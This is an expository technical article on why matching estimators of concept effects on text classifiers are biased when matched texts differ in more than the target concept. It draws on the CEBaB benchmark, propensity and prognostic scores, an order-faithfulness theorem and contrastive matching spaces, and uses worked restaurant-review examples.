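# Bias of matching estimators when matched texts differ in more than the target concept

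## How matched texts are used to measure a concept's effect on a classifier

A text classifier assigns a label or a score to a text, such as a star rating for a restaurant review. People who build or audit classifiers often want to know how much one property of the text, such as the rudeness of a waiter or the gender of a job applicant, affects the output. Matching is an easy way to estimate this. The analyst pairs each text with a similar one in which the property is different, runs the classifier on both, and takes the difference between the outputs as the property's effect. The paired texts usually differ in other ways too, and those differences may also affect the outputs. If these additional effects do not cancel out over many pairs, the matching estimator is biased.

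*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses this toy review as an example: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Suppose a classifier predicts 3.4 stars for it. (All predictions for the toy reviews in this section are made up.) To find out how much the service affects the prediction, we would ideally have the same review with a friendly waiter. If the classifier predicted 4.6 stars for that version, the change in service would raise the prediction by 1.2 stars.

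The classifier under study is the *explained classifier*, f, and its output on a text is the *outcome*. Service is the *target concept*. The version with the friendly waiter is the *counterfactual text*, which is how the text would have read if only the target concept and whatever it causes had been different.

### The concept effect

Abraham and colleagues call the quantity in the example the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE. For a text x in which the concept C has the value c, the effect of a change to c′ is

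ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′), ε ] − f(x)

The last term is the classifier's output on the actual text. In the first term, do(C = c′) means that somebody sets the concept to c′ and lets the change carry through to the text. The symbol ε, which *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses in its version of the definition, stands for the background circumstances, here the rest of the evening and the reviewer's writing habits, which stay fixed. E is an average over any remaining randomness. If the concepts and circumstances fully determine the text, there is a single counterfactual text x′ and the effect is f(x′) − f(x). Many classifiers return a probability for each class, here for each number of stars, so the effect is strictly a list of five differences. The toy example reduces these to one number.

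When concepts influence each other, a concept's total effect includes the effects of whatever it causes. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, give the example of a patient who describes symptoms in a message to an online doctor. A bad cough can cause a sore throat, so with a milder cough the throat might have been less sore. The cough's total effect on a diagnostic classifier includes the classifier's response to that improvement. An analyst who wants only the direct effect must also hold the sore throat fixed.

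The average version of the definition is older. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, introduced it for image classifiers, and Amir Feder and colleagues carried it over to text in *CausaLM* (2020):

CaCE(c → c′) = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

Changing a concept's value can give a different result from comparing cases that already differ in that value, as an experiment by Goyal and colleagues shows. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Changing a bar from red to green left its prediction unchanged, so the CaCE of colour was zero. But if the two orientations are equally common and the network makes no mistakes, it predicts "vertical"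 for 90% of the green images and 10% of the red ones, a gap of 0.8 even though colour has no effect. Orientation is a *confounding concept* because it is correlated with the target concept in the data and also affects the classifier's output, without being an effect of the target concept. Matching is meant to remove this kind of error by comparing cases that are otherwise alike.

Analysts need matching because they never see the counterfactual text. The reviewer had one dinner, with one waiter, and wrote one review. We can't know what she would have written after the same dinner with a friendlier waiter, and it might differ from her actual review by more than one adjective. Gat and colleagues point out that recovering the counterfactual text exactly would take complete knowledge of the process that produced the original. Toker and colleagues distinguish this textual counterfactual from the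 prediction counterfactual, which is the classifier's output on that text. Given the text, getting the prediction takes one more run of the classifier, so all the difficulty is in obtaining the text.

### From a text to its nearest match

Matching uses a real text in place of the missing one. The procedure that Gat and colleagues describe has four steps when applied to the lobster review.

1. From a stock of labelled reviews, the *candidate set*, keep those in which the service is positive.
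2. Measure how similar each of them is to the lobster review. Gat and colleagues pass every text through a language model that turns it into a vector of numbers, and compare vectors by the cosine of the angle between them.
3. Take the most similar candidate, m₁(x), or the K most similar, m₁(x) to m_K(x).
4. Run the classifier on the review and on its matches, and subtract.

With one match, the estimate of the ICaCE is

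f(m₁(x)) − f(x)

and with K matches it is the average of K such differences:

(1/K) Σₖ ( f(mₖ(x)) − f(x) ), with k running from 1 to K.

The *matching space* is the set of labels or vectors the analyst uses to measure similarity. Abraham and colleagues use only labels. They predict the review's food, service, ambiance and noise labels with a separate model, change the service label to the new value, and randomly select a real review with the resulting combination. They intended this method as a simple baseline, but it did better than most of the elaborate explanation methods they tested.

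For the lobster review, Gat and colleagues give "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" as an example of a valid match. Like the counterfactual text, it is positive about food, ambiance and service and does not mention noise. The review and its match form a *matched pair*. If the classifier predicts 4.9 stars for the match, the estimated effect of service is 4.9 − 3.4 = 1.5 stars, while the true effect is 1.2. The two texts also differ in the dish, the wording and how strongly they praise the food. Each of these is an *off-target difference*, a difference that the change in service did not cause.

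Taking several matches helps with some of this. Gat and colleagues define an approximate counterfactual as a text on which the classifier's output equals its output on the true counterfactual text plus an error that is zero on average. Under that assumption, the estimated CaCE is right on average, and a larger K makes individual estimates vary less. They also prove that such estimates rank concepts in the correct order of effect. These results depend on the error being zero on average. It would not be if reviewers who liked the service also tended to be warmer about everything else, in ways the matching space does not capture. Ten matches would then be too warm, just as one would, and averaging them would not reduce the error.

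To estimate the CaCE, the analyst repeats the procedure over a whole dataset. If a text has the old or new value of the concept, the analyst matches it to a text with the other value. If it has some third value, such as a review that never mentions the service, the analyst matches it to one text with the old value and one with the new.

### The CEBaB restaurant reviews

Checking a matching estimator's accuracy requires knowing the true effect. For text, the standard dataset is CEBaB, which Abraham and colleagues built for this purpose. It includes a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

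The graph has four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each is positive, negative or unknown, where "unknown" means that the review does not express it. All four have arrows to the review text and to the star rating. An unobserved variable U, the state of affairs at the restaurant, influences all four and so makes them correlated in the data. For example, a badly run restaurant may well have both cold food and sullen staff. Gat and colleagues draw a second unobserved variable, V, for features such as style, syntax and length, with an arrow only to the text. A last arrow goes from the text to the classifier's output.

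The graph shows which variables an analyst should match on. Service affects the output through the text, and this is the effect of interest. But service is also associated with the output through U, which affects both service and food, and food affects the output through the text. Holding food, ambiance and noise fixed blocks all such indirect paths. The analyst must not match on the reviewer's own star rating, because service and food both affect it. Among reviews with the same rating, those with worse service will tend to have better food, so matching on the rating would create an unwanted association between the two.

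Style and length are part of V, which has no connection with service in the graph, so differences in them average out over enough pairs and do not affect the CaCE estimate. The ICaCE, however, holds V fixed by definition, so a match in a different style is inadequate even if its labels agree. Gat and colleagues add that the CaCE estimate can also be wrong when the candidate set is small and the classifier has learned, for instance, that long reviews are negative. The absence of an arrow between V and service is also an assumption. If grumpy people both complain about waiters and write at length, length is a confounder and the graph is wrong.

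To obtain the reference effects, Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 original reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. They gave crowdworkers a review and an editing goal, such as making the service positive or removing any sign of its quality, and told them to keep everything else constant. Including the edited versions, the dataset has 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text for the four concepts and five gave it a star rating, and a label counts when at least three workers agree. The majority label matched the goal in 99% of the edits.

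An edit pair is two texts that come from the same original and differ only in the label of one concept. There are 851 such pairs for negative versus positive service. Running the explained classifier on both texts and subtracting one output from the other gives a reference ICaCE, and averaging these over pairs gives a reference CaCE. Abraham and colleagues did this for BERT, a language model they trained further to predict ratings of one to five stars. They also computed the corresponding change in human raters' star ratings.

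| Change from negative to positive | Human raters (stars) | BERT (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of figures well aligned, and the order of the concepts is the same in both. But service moves BERT's ratings by over 0.4 of a star more than it moves the human raters'. A matching estimator applied to BERT should still return 1.42, because its purpose is to measure what BERT does, whether or not that is sensible.

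The references are themselves approximations. In 176 cases the dataset has two edits of the same review toward the same goal, and their majority ratings mostly differ by no more than one star, a small but real difference. Some edits clearly change more than they should. In a random sample that Abraham and colleagues print, one edit meant to change ambiance from negative to unknown turns "We hated our afternoon" into "We loved our afternoon", and the rating goes from one star to five. Averaging over hundreds of pairs evens out the quirks of single workers but not the habits they share. Toker and colleagues argue that people who edit a finished text share a habit of changing as little as they can, whereas a different experience might have led the reviewer to write a different review.

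*LIBERTy*, the benchmark of Toker and colleagues, uses the language model GPT-4o instead of human editors. The model writes each text from a list of concept values, an author persona and a template, with the randomness in its word choice switched off. To get the counterfactual text, the researchers change one concept, work out which other concepts change as a result, and have the model write again from the same persona and template. The reference effects are exact for this artificial process, with the drawback that no person wrote the texts.

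### Why the error lies in the pairs

Matching came to this problem from fields like medicine and economics, where its main weakness is unmeasured confounders. Two patients with identical records can differ in diet or income, which may affect both who takes a drug and who recovers. As Goyal and colleagues note, the output of a fixed classifier depends on the concepts only through the input, by a mechanism that can be inspected. A reviewer's bad mood, for example, can lower the predicted rating only if it affects what she writes, so no confounder acts from outside the text. A patient also can't go through the same illness twice, but an analyst can run the classifier on any text, real or invented.

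Matching cannot remove confounding by holding the whole text fixed, because the text contains the concept. For example, changing what the lobster review says about the waiter requires changing some of its words.

Statisticians express the obstacle through a condition called *overlap*: texts with and without the target concept must both occur at every value of the features held fixed. If B stands for those features, then for every value b

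0 < Pr(C = c′ | B = b) < 1

When B consists of the labels for food, ambiance and noise, the condition is reasonable, since restaurants with good food can have rude or friendly waiters. When B is the full text, the condition fails completely, because words like "rude waiter" determine the concept. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, show that a detailed numerical representation of the text can be nearly as bad. They study the effect of texts on human readers, but their argument concerns only the text and the concept, so it also applies to classifiers. Let R be the lowest error rate any predictor could achieve in recovering the concept from the representation. Then the share of texts for which the probability above lies between α and 1 − α is at most R/α. If a predictor recovers the concept with 1% errors, at most 10% of the texts have a probability between 0.1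 and 0.9, and for the rest the representation nearly determines the concept.

An analyst must therefore match on less than the whole text, and whatever she leaves out is free to differ within the pair. The cost of this is easy to write down. Subtract the true effect from the estimate with one match m, and the output on the original review drops out:

( f(m) − f(x) ) − ( f(x′) − f(x) ) = f(m) − f(x′)

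In the toy example, this is 4.9 − 4.6 = 0.3 stars, the change in the classifier's rating when the text mentions a cozy room and great pizza instead of the excellent decor and lobster in the counterfactual text.

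## What makes up the error of a matched comparison

In the lobster example, the matched estimate was 0.3 stars too high because the match differed from the counterfactual text in more than the service. The size of such an error depends on how far the texts differ in each feature and how strongly the classifier reacts to that feature. This is easiest to see for an additive classifier, whose output is a sum with a separate term for each feature:

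f(x) = β₀ + β_C · C(x) + Σⱼ βⱼ · Zⱼ(x)

Here C(x) is 0 if the target concept has its old value and 1 if it has the new one. Each Zⱼ is another feature, such as the quality of the food or the number of words, and βⱼ is the classifier's sensitivity to it. Suppose for now that the target concept does not influence the other features. Then the concept effect is β_C for every text, and the matched difference is

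f(m) − f(x) = β_C + Σⱼ βⱼ · ( Zⱼ(m) − Zⱼ(x) )

The sum at the end is the error. For the lobster review, the classifier might give 0.4 stars more for a cozy atmosphere than for excellent decor, and 0.1 stars less for great pizza than for excellent lobster, so the error would be 0.3 stars.

A feature adds to the error only if the pair differs in it and the classifier reacts to it. The same matches can therefore be good enough for one classifier and misleading for another. Gat and colleagues consider it an advantage of matching that the matches don't depend on the explained classifier, so one set can be used to compare several classifiers. But if one classifier has learned to rate long reviews as negative and another has not, differences in length will distort only the first classifier's estimates. The two may then seem to respond differently to service when they don't.

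### A worked example with BERT

Over many pairs, the error of the average is found by multiplying each feature's sensitivity by the average difference in that feature, called the *residual imbalance*, and adding up the results. The table below uses the effects that Abraham and colleagues measured for BERT in place of the sensitivities, along with invented imbalances.

| Target concept | True effect (stars) | What else changes in the matches | Added error | Estimate |
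|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.90 | Service, negative to positive, in 20% of pairs | 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.28 | 2.18 |
| Service | 1.42 | Nothing | 0 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 1.27 | Food, negative to positive, in 10% of pairs | 0.10 × 1.90 = 0.19 | 1.46 |

The error in the ambiance estimate changes the ranking by making ambiance seem to matter more than service, while the larger error in the food estimate does not change it. The true effects of ambiance and service are only 0.15 stars apart, so an imbalance of 8% in food is enough to swap them. For service to overtake food, food would need to become positive in just over 25% of the service pairs. Both percentages are net, since pairs in which the food gets worse cancel pairs in which it gets better.

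A match can also cause an error by omitting something the original text mentions. Abraham and colleagues found that removing a complaint about the service from a review raises BERT's rating by 0.89 stars on average, and that adding praise to a review that did not mention the service raises it by 0.45. If 20% of the food matches do not mention the service where the original review complains about it, the food estimate rises by 0.18 stars.

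### When concepts interact

BERT cannot be strictly additive. Its effects for food, service, ambiance and noise sum to 5.34 stars, so in an additive classifier a review would gain 5.34 stars if all four went from negative to positive. A scale from one to five stars has room for only 4. The effect of one concept must depend on the values of the others, which statisticians call an interaction. With one other concept Z, and both concepts coded 0 for negative and 1 for positive, the simplest case is

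f(x) = β₀ + β_C · C(x) + β_Z · Z(x) + γ · C(x) · Z(x)

The true effect of changing C from 0 to 1 is now β_C + γ · Z(x), which varies from text to text. If the match also differs in Z, the error is

(β_Z + γ) · ( Z(m) − Z(x) )

γ appears because the match and the counterfactual text both have the new value of C, so the error depends on how sensitive the classifier is to Z after C has changed.

Suppose a classifier gives these ratings:

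| | Negative service | Positive service |
|---|---|---|
| Negative food | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Positive food | 3.6 | 4.6 |

For a review with bad food and bad service, better food would raise the rating by 3.6 − 1.5 = 2.1 stars. A match that also has good service gives 4.6 − 1.5 = 3.1, which is 1.0 too high. For a review with good food and good service, worse food would change the rating by 3.0 − 4.6 = −1.6 stars. A match that also has bad service gives 1.5 − 4.6 = −3.1, which is 1.5 too low. The mismatch in service is the same size in both cases, but the error is 50% larger in the second.

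The 0.28-star error for food in the worked example is therefore approximate. It uses BERT's average response to service over all edit pairs, while the exact figure would use the response among reviews with good food. That response is probably smaller, since those reviews' ratings have less room to rise.

Interactions also make the estimate depend on which texts get a match. If an analyst finds matches mainly for reviews with good food, she estimates the average effect for those reviews. That average can differ from the CaCE even if the texts in every pair differ only in the target concept.

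### Noise and bias

Every off-target difference counts in full in the estimate for a single text. Averaging over many pairs removes noise, the differences that go in either direction equally often, but not bias, which comes from differences that tend to occur together with the target concept.

Suppose the ambiance estimates for single reviews have an average of 1.46 stars and a standard deviation of 0.8. With 400 independent pairs, the standard error of the average is 0.8/√400 = 0.04 stars, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.38 to 1.54, which excludes the true effect of 1.27. With 40,000 pairs, the interval would extend less than 0.01 stars to either side of 1.46, so the analyst would be more confident in an estimate that is still 0.19 stars too high.

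Noise appears to be a large part of the error in single-text estimates. Gat and colleagues measured the distance between estimated and reference ICaCEs on CEBaB for five classifiers, averaging three distance measures. When they matched on concept labels, the average distance was 0.58 with one match per text and 0.49 with ten. It was 0.54 when they drew ten reviews at random from those with the new value of the target concept. Ten random reviews gave a lower average distance than one matched review, even though random draws do nothing to balance the other concepts. A method can evidently score better on this measure without becoming less biased.

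Adding matches reduces the error only up to a point. With the matching model that Gat and colleagues trained, the error for one of the classifiers fell until each text had about 20 matches and then rose. At 100 matches it was as high as with a single match. Later matches resemble the original text less, so at some point the extra mismatch outweighs the reduction in noise.

### Where the differences come from

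**Correlated concepts.** Matching on labels can balance only the concepts that have labels. CEBaB, for example, has no label for price. If restaurants with better service also tend to be better value, and reviewers mention this, the estimated effect of service will include some of the classifier's response to price. Matching on a numerical representation of the whole text can take price into account, but the matched reviews may still differ on price or food.

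**Style and length.** CEBaB's causal graph leaves style and length unconnected to the target concept. Suppose instead that reviews that complain about the service are on average 40 words longer than reviews that praise it, and that the classifier lowers its predicted rating by 0.05 stars for every ten extra words. Matching that ignores length then adds 0.2 stars to the estimated effect of better service. How much of this is error depends on why the extra words are there. If the reviewer needs 15 of them to describe what the waiter did, those 15 result from the bad service and belong to its effect. The other 25 might be there because people who complain about waiters are wordy in general, in which case their contribution is error.

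**Wrong labels.** Analysts often use a model to label the concepts, and the model makes mistakes. Mistakes about the target concept usually make its effect look smaller. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, derived by how much. They studied the effects of texts on readers, but the arithmetic is the same when a classifier takes the reader's place. If the effect and the error rates are the same for all texts, their result becomes

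estimate = true effect × (1 − ε₀ − ε₁)

where ε₀ is the share of texts labelled positive that are really negative, and ε₁ is the share of texts labelled negative that are really positive. Say these are 10% and 5% for service. The outputs on the "positive" side are then too low by 0.10 × 1.42 stars on average, and those on the "negative" side too high by 0.05 × 1.42. The estimate is 1.42 × 0.85 = 1.21 stars, which is below the true effect of ambiance.

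Pryzant and colleagues estimated the effect of positive reviews on clicks, using 17,000 Amazon music reviews and simulated clicks. In one setting, a positive review raised the chance of a click by 9.9 percentage points. When they labelled the reviews with a list of positive words and adjusted only for the type of product, their estimate was 6.7 points. Using better labels and adjusting for the rest of the text raised the estimate to 9.4 points. When fewer than 80% of the labels were correct, no method recovered the effect well.

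The formula holds only if the analyst has also adjusted for everything else in the text that affects the outcome. Pryzant and colleagues prove that the bias can otherwise be any size. In an example they constructed to show this, a positive review lowered the chance of a click by 15.0 points, but the estimate from the word list was an increase of 6.3 points. Their adjustment for the text changed the estimate to 0.5, with a standard error of 1.3, which removed the wrong sign but did not recover the effect.

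Matching leaves some confounding in place when the labels of the *other* concepts contain mistakes. Suppose an analyst wants the effect of ambiance and matches on food labels that are right 90% of the time, whatever the ambiance. The food is really good in 80% of the reviews with positive ambiance and 40% of those with negative ambiance. Among reviews labeled "good food", the food is really good in 97% of those with positive ambiance and 86% of those with negative ambiance. Among reviews labeled "bad food", it is really good in 31% and 7%. So although the labels agree in every pair, the food is good more often in the reviews with positive ambiance. If the two kinds of ambiance are equally common, the average imbalance is 17 percentage points, which adds 0.32 stars to the estimated effect of ambiance. Without matching, the imbalance would be 40 points, so labels with 90% accuracy remove only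 a little over half of the confounding. Error rates of this order are realistic. The BERT model that Abraham and colleagues trained to label CEBaB's concepts has a macro-F1 score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

### Differences that the concept itself causes

The derivation at the start assumed that the target concept does not influence the other features. When it does, some differences within a pair are part of the effect being estimated. For example, a patient's cough can cause a sore throat. Suppose a classifier adds 0.30 to the probability of some disease if the message describes a bad cough, and 0.20 if it describes a sore throat. Suppose also that 60% of patients with a bad cough have a sore throat, compared with 20% of the others. The cough causes 25 percentage points of this 40-point difference, and infections that produce both symptoms account for the other 15.

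The direct effect of the cough is then 0.30, and its total effect is 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.35. An analyst who matches on the sore throat gets 0.30, which is right for the direct effect but too low for the total effect. One who ignores the sore throat gets 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.38, which is too high for both. A pair of messages doesn't show whether a sore throat came from the cough or from an infection, so the analyst needs a causal graph to decide what to match on.

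Generating the counterfactual text with a language model has the same problem. Gat and colleagues told GPT-4 that a cough can affect the throat and asked it to weaken the cough in a patient's message. In one version GPT-4 downplayed the possible change to the throat, and in another it made the throat clearly less sore. Such versions give the right total effect only if they occur in the right proportions, and Gat and colleagues warn that a language model may not produce those proportions.

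The effect to estimate depends on the analyst's question. In the CV-screening dataset of Toker and colleagues, an applicant's gender influences the applicant's quality rating only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. If a classifier uses only education and experience, gender has no direct effect on its output, and an analyst can see this by comparing pairs of CVs with equal education and experience. Gender still has a total effect, because a different gender would have led to a different education and career. An auditor needs the direct effect to learn whether the classifier reacts to signs of gender, and the total effect to learn whether the applicant would have fared differently as a man.

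Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, draw a related distinction. They divide a text into focal language, which expresses the target concept, and non-focal language, which is everything else. In film scripts, for example, humour tends to go with optimism. The *natural effect* of humour is the difference in outcome between humorous and other scripts as they occur, with optimism and whatever else comes along. The *isolated effect* is the difference when the non-focal language has the same distribution on both sides. With a(X) for the target concept and Z for the non-focal language, it is

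E[ Y(a = 1, Z) − Y(a = 0, Z) ], with Z drawn from the same distribution P* in both terms

The analyst can take P* from the non-focal language of the whole corpus or of only the texts that have the concept. This choice makes no difference if the classifier is additive, but it does if the classifier has interactions. Lin and colleagues have human readers in mind, so their Y is a reader's response. For a classifier, Y is f.

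If the sore throat is the only other feature of the patients' messages, the example gives a value for each of these effects:

| Effect of a bad cough | What else may differ between the two sides | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Sore throat, for any reason | 0.38 |
| Total | Sore throat, as far as the cough causes it | 0.35 |
| Direct or isolated | Nothing | 0.30 |

An unmatched comparison estimates the natural effect. This effect is a reasonable measure of how differently a classifier will treat two groups of texts, but it depends on the corpus as much as on the classifier. It would change in a season with fewer infections even if the classifier stayed the same. An analyst who wants the isolated effect but matches imperfectly will often get an estimate between the isolated and natural effects, because residual imbalance leaves part of the natural difference in the estimate. Lin and colleagues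 also derive a bound on the error from non-focal features that the analyst left out.

### The order-faithfulness theorem

Many people who use concept effects care more about the ranking than the exact numbers. For example, someone checking a hiring model may only want to know whether gender matters more than experience. Gat and colleagues call a method *order-faithful* if, for any two concept changes, it scores the first higher on average exactly when the first has the higher CaCE. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful.

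The error ε of an approximate counterfactual is zero on average by definition, so the expected estimate for each concept equals its CaCE. The expected estimates are therefore in the same order as the true effects.

So the theorem rests entirely on E[ε] = 0. For a matched text, ε is f(m) − f(x′), the error that this section has taken apart, and its average is not zero when there is residual imbalance in a feature to which the classifier reacts, unless the errors from several features happen to cancel. Write b₁ and b₂ for the average errors of two concepts. Then

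E[estimate₁] − E[estimate₂] = (CaCE₁ − CaCE₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

Bias does not change the ranking of concepts if it is the same for all of them. It reverses the order of two concepts if it favours the weaker one by more than the gap between their true effects. In the worked example, the true effects of service and ambiance differ by 0.15 stars, and their biases differ by 0.19.

The other half of the theorem covers what Gat and colleagues call non-causal methods, which use only the texts, the classifier's outputs and the values of the target concept. Any such method gets the order of two effects wrong on some data. To prove this, they start from a case in which the method is right and the two effects differ by d. They add a hidden variable that determines the value of one concept, and give the classifier two extra terms of size 2d, one that depends on the concept and one on the hidden variable.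 In the observed data the terms always cancel, so the outputs and the method's answer stay the same. But changing the concept while the hidden variable stays fixed breaks the cancellation, which shifts the concept's true effect by 2d and reverses the true order.

This classifier reads the hidden variable directly, which a real text classifier cannot do, but an unlabelled feature of the text that is correlated with the concept, such as price, can play the same role. By this definition, matching on a fixed numerical representation of the texts is also a non-causal method, since it uses only texts, outputs and the values of the target concept. The two halves of the theorem do not contradict each other, because in the data where such matching fails, its errors do not average to zero. But the "always" in the first half does not guarantee that the result holds for any particular way of choosing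 matches.

Toker and colleagues turned order-faithfulness into a score. For each text, each pair of concept changes and each class the classifier can predict, they check whether the two estimated effects are in the same order as the reference effects. The score is the share of checks where the orders agree, so guessing would give about 0.5. Averaged over three datasets and five classifiers, the five matching methods scored between 0.64 and 0.74. The theorem is about average effects, but the score compares effects on single texts, so both noise and bias lower it.

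Toker and colleagues also ranked the concepts by average effect, which is closer to what the theorem covers, and reported the top three for one classifier in each dataset. In disease detection, the best matching method found the right three concepts but swapped the second and third. In each of the other two datasets, it found two of the three. In the workplace-violence dataset, for example, it listed the nurses' seniority where the reference ranking has their department. Each dataset has only about a thousand test pairs for at least eight concepts, so some of these mistakes may also be noise.

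## How the error depends on what the texts are matched on

Two reviews can be close together in one matching space and far apart in another. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has nearly the same topics and words as "Awful lobster and decor, but friendly waiter", so a general-purpose language model may give the two similar vectors even though their food and ambiance labels are opposite. The matching space therefore determines which off-target differences remain in the pairs.

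### Labels, general embeddings and propensity scores

The simplest method matches texts on their predicted concept labels, as Abraham and colleagues do in their baseline, Approx. It ignores every feature without a label, and it finds no match if no review has the required combination of labels. In that case, Toker and colleagues accept a review that differs from the required combination in one label. They also propose a softer version, ConVecs, which joins the predicted probabilities for all concepts into one vector and compares vectors by cosine similarity. If the labelling model is only 55% sure that a review praises the ambiance, ConVecs tends to match it with other borderline reviews, while Approx treats it like any other review labelled positive for ambiance.

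Matching on general text embeddings requires labels only for the target concept. Gat and colleagues tried two models: RoBERTa, a language model they used without further training, and a Sentence Transformer, which is trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Such vectors reflect the dish, style and length as well as the quality of the food. But nothing in the models' training makes food quality count for more than the choice of dish, even if the classifier being explained reacts only to quality.

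The *propensity score* comes from medical statistics. It is the probability that a text has the new value of the target concept, given its other features:

e(z) = Pr(C = c′ | Z = z)

Among texts with the same score, the features Z have the same distribution whether or not the text has the concept, so an analyst can match on the score instead of on every feature. This works only if Z leaves out the target concept. Gat and colleagues computed the score with a model that reads the whole review, including the remarks about the service. Such a model would put the probability of positive service near 0 for the lobster review and near 1 for almost every candidate. This problem arises in any space that reveals the concept. The candidates closest to the lobster review would be those in which the model barely detects the praise for the service, and these need not describe similar food or ambiance.

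### Matching on the outcome

A propensity score summarises features by how well they predict the concept. A *prognostic score* summarises them by how they affect the outcome. It is the output to expect from a text with given features when the target concept has one fixed value:

g(z) = E[ f(X) | C = c′, Z = z ]

The fixed value here is the new one, c′, because the match stands in for the counterfactual text and both of them have that value. For the additive classifier of the previous section, two texts with the same prognostic score satisfy

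Σⱼ βⱼ · ( Zⱼ(m) − Zⱼ(x) ) = 0

The left side is the error of the matched difference. Matching on a correct prognostic score therefore removes the error even if the texts still differ in many features, because the effects of those differences cancel. For example, a match could describe slightly better food and slightly worse decor than the lobster review does.

Neither Gat and colleagues nor Toker and colleagues tested a prognostic score in this strict sense. They trained an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector, to predict the outcome label from the whole text, and then matched on the vectors. In restaurant reviews the label is the star rating, which depends on the service as well as on everything else. If a review and its match have different service but the same predicted rating, other features must make up for the service:

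β_C + Σⱼ βⱼ · ( Zⱼ(m) − Zⱼ(x) ) = 0

This time the left side is the whole matched difference, so the estimated effect is zero regardless of the size of the true effect. The match for the lobster review would be a review that also gets 3.4 stars but describes a friendly waiter and worse food or decor.

The encoder's vector contains more than a predicted rating, however. Suppose that one direction of the vector represents service, another food and a third ambiance, each scaled by its effect on the rating. The squared distance between the review and a candidate is then

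β_C² + Σⱼ βⱼ² · ( Zⱼ(m) − Zⱼ(x) )²

All candidates have the new value of the target concept, so β_C² is the same for each of them and does not affect their ranking. The nearest candidate is the one that matches the review on the features that most affect the rating, which is what the analyst needs. Outcome training can produce a very good matching space or a very bad one, depending on whether the encoder represents the features separately or merges them into one overall rating.

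### Learning a space from generated counterfactuals

Gat and colleagues designed a space specifically for matching. They started from a Sentence Transformer and trained it, separately for each target concept, to rank four kinds of text by similarity to the original. For a change of service from negative to positive, they illustrate these as follows:

| Rank | Kind of text | Example for the lobster review |
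|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counterfactual: only the service has changed | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." |
| 2 | Valid match: a different review with the right labels | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." |
| 3 | Wrong edit: a concept other than the service has changed | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." |
| 4 | Invalid match: a different review with wrong labels | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." |

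Gat and colleagues used ChatGPT to write up to ten counterfactuals per review, as well as the wrong edits. They discarded any counterfactual in which a labelling model detected a change to another concept. They ranked wrong edits above invalid matches because an edit at least keeps the original's style and syntax.

The training uses a *contrastive loss*, a penalty that is small when the original is more similar to one set of texts, P, than to another set, N. With s for cosine similarity, it is

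L(x, P, N) = −log [ Σₚ exp(s(x,p)/τ) / ( Σₚ exp(s(x,p)/τ) + Σₙ exp(s(x,n)/τ) ) ]

where p runs over P and n over N. The constant τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the penalty reacts to differences in similarity. With one text in each set, the loss simplifies to log(1 + exp((s(x,n) − s(x,p))/τ)). If the similarity is 0.8 for the preferred text and 0.6 for the other, the loss is 0.13. If the similarities are the other way round, it is 2.13. Four kinds of text form six pairs, and the full objective adds up one such loss for each pair, always with the higher-ranked kind as P.

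The generated counterfactuals are used to bring in unlabeled features. A valid match shares only its labels with the original, but a counterfactual also shares the writer's style and the text's length, so training on counterfactuals should make the encoder count style and length as part of similarity.

### Results on CEBaB

Gat and colleagues compared the spaces on CEBaB in 2023. They split 1,463 reviews into two halves, using one to train the matching models and the other as the candidate set. They explained DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on the star ratings, and two sizes of Llama 2 that they prompted for a rating. For 24 concept changes, they compared the estimated ICaCEs with references from human-written edits.

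The estimate and the reference are each a list of five changes in probability, one for each star rating. The *L2 distance* is the ordinary distance between the two lists. The *cosine distance* compares only their directions, and is 0 if the directions agree and 1 if they are unrelated. The *norm difference* compares only their magnitudes. The table shows the average of each measure over the five classifiers, and lower values are better.

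| Matching space | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Mean, one match | Mean, ten matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review with the new value | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity score | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Outcome-trained encoder | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Sentence Transformer | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Concept labels (Approx) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
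| Contrastive embedding | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Matching in the best space reduced the error by only about a fifth compared with random matching. RoBERTa without further training scored 0.59, the same as the Sentence Transformer. Matching on the propensity score was worse than picking reviews at random.

Much of the remaining error seems to come from the candidate set. When Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to it, the error of the contrastive embedding fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The embedding nearly always matches a text to its counterfactual when that counterfactual is available, but a real candidate set never contains it.

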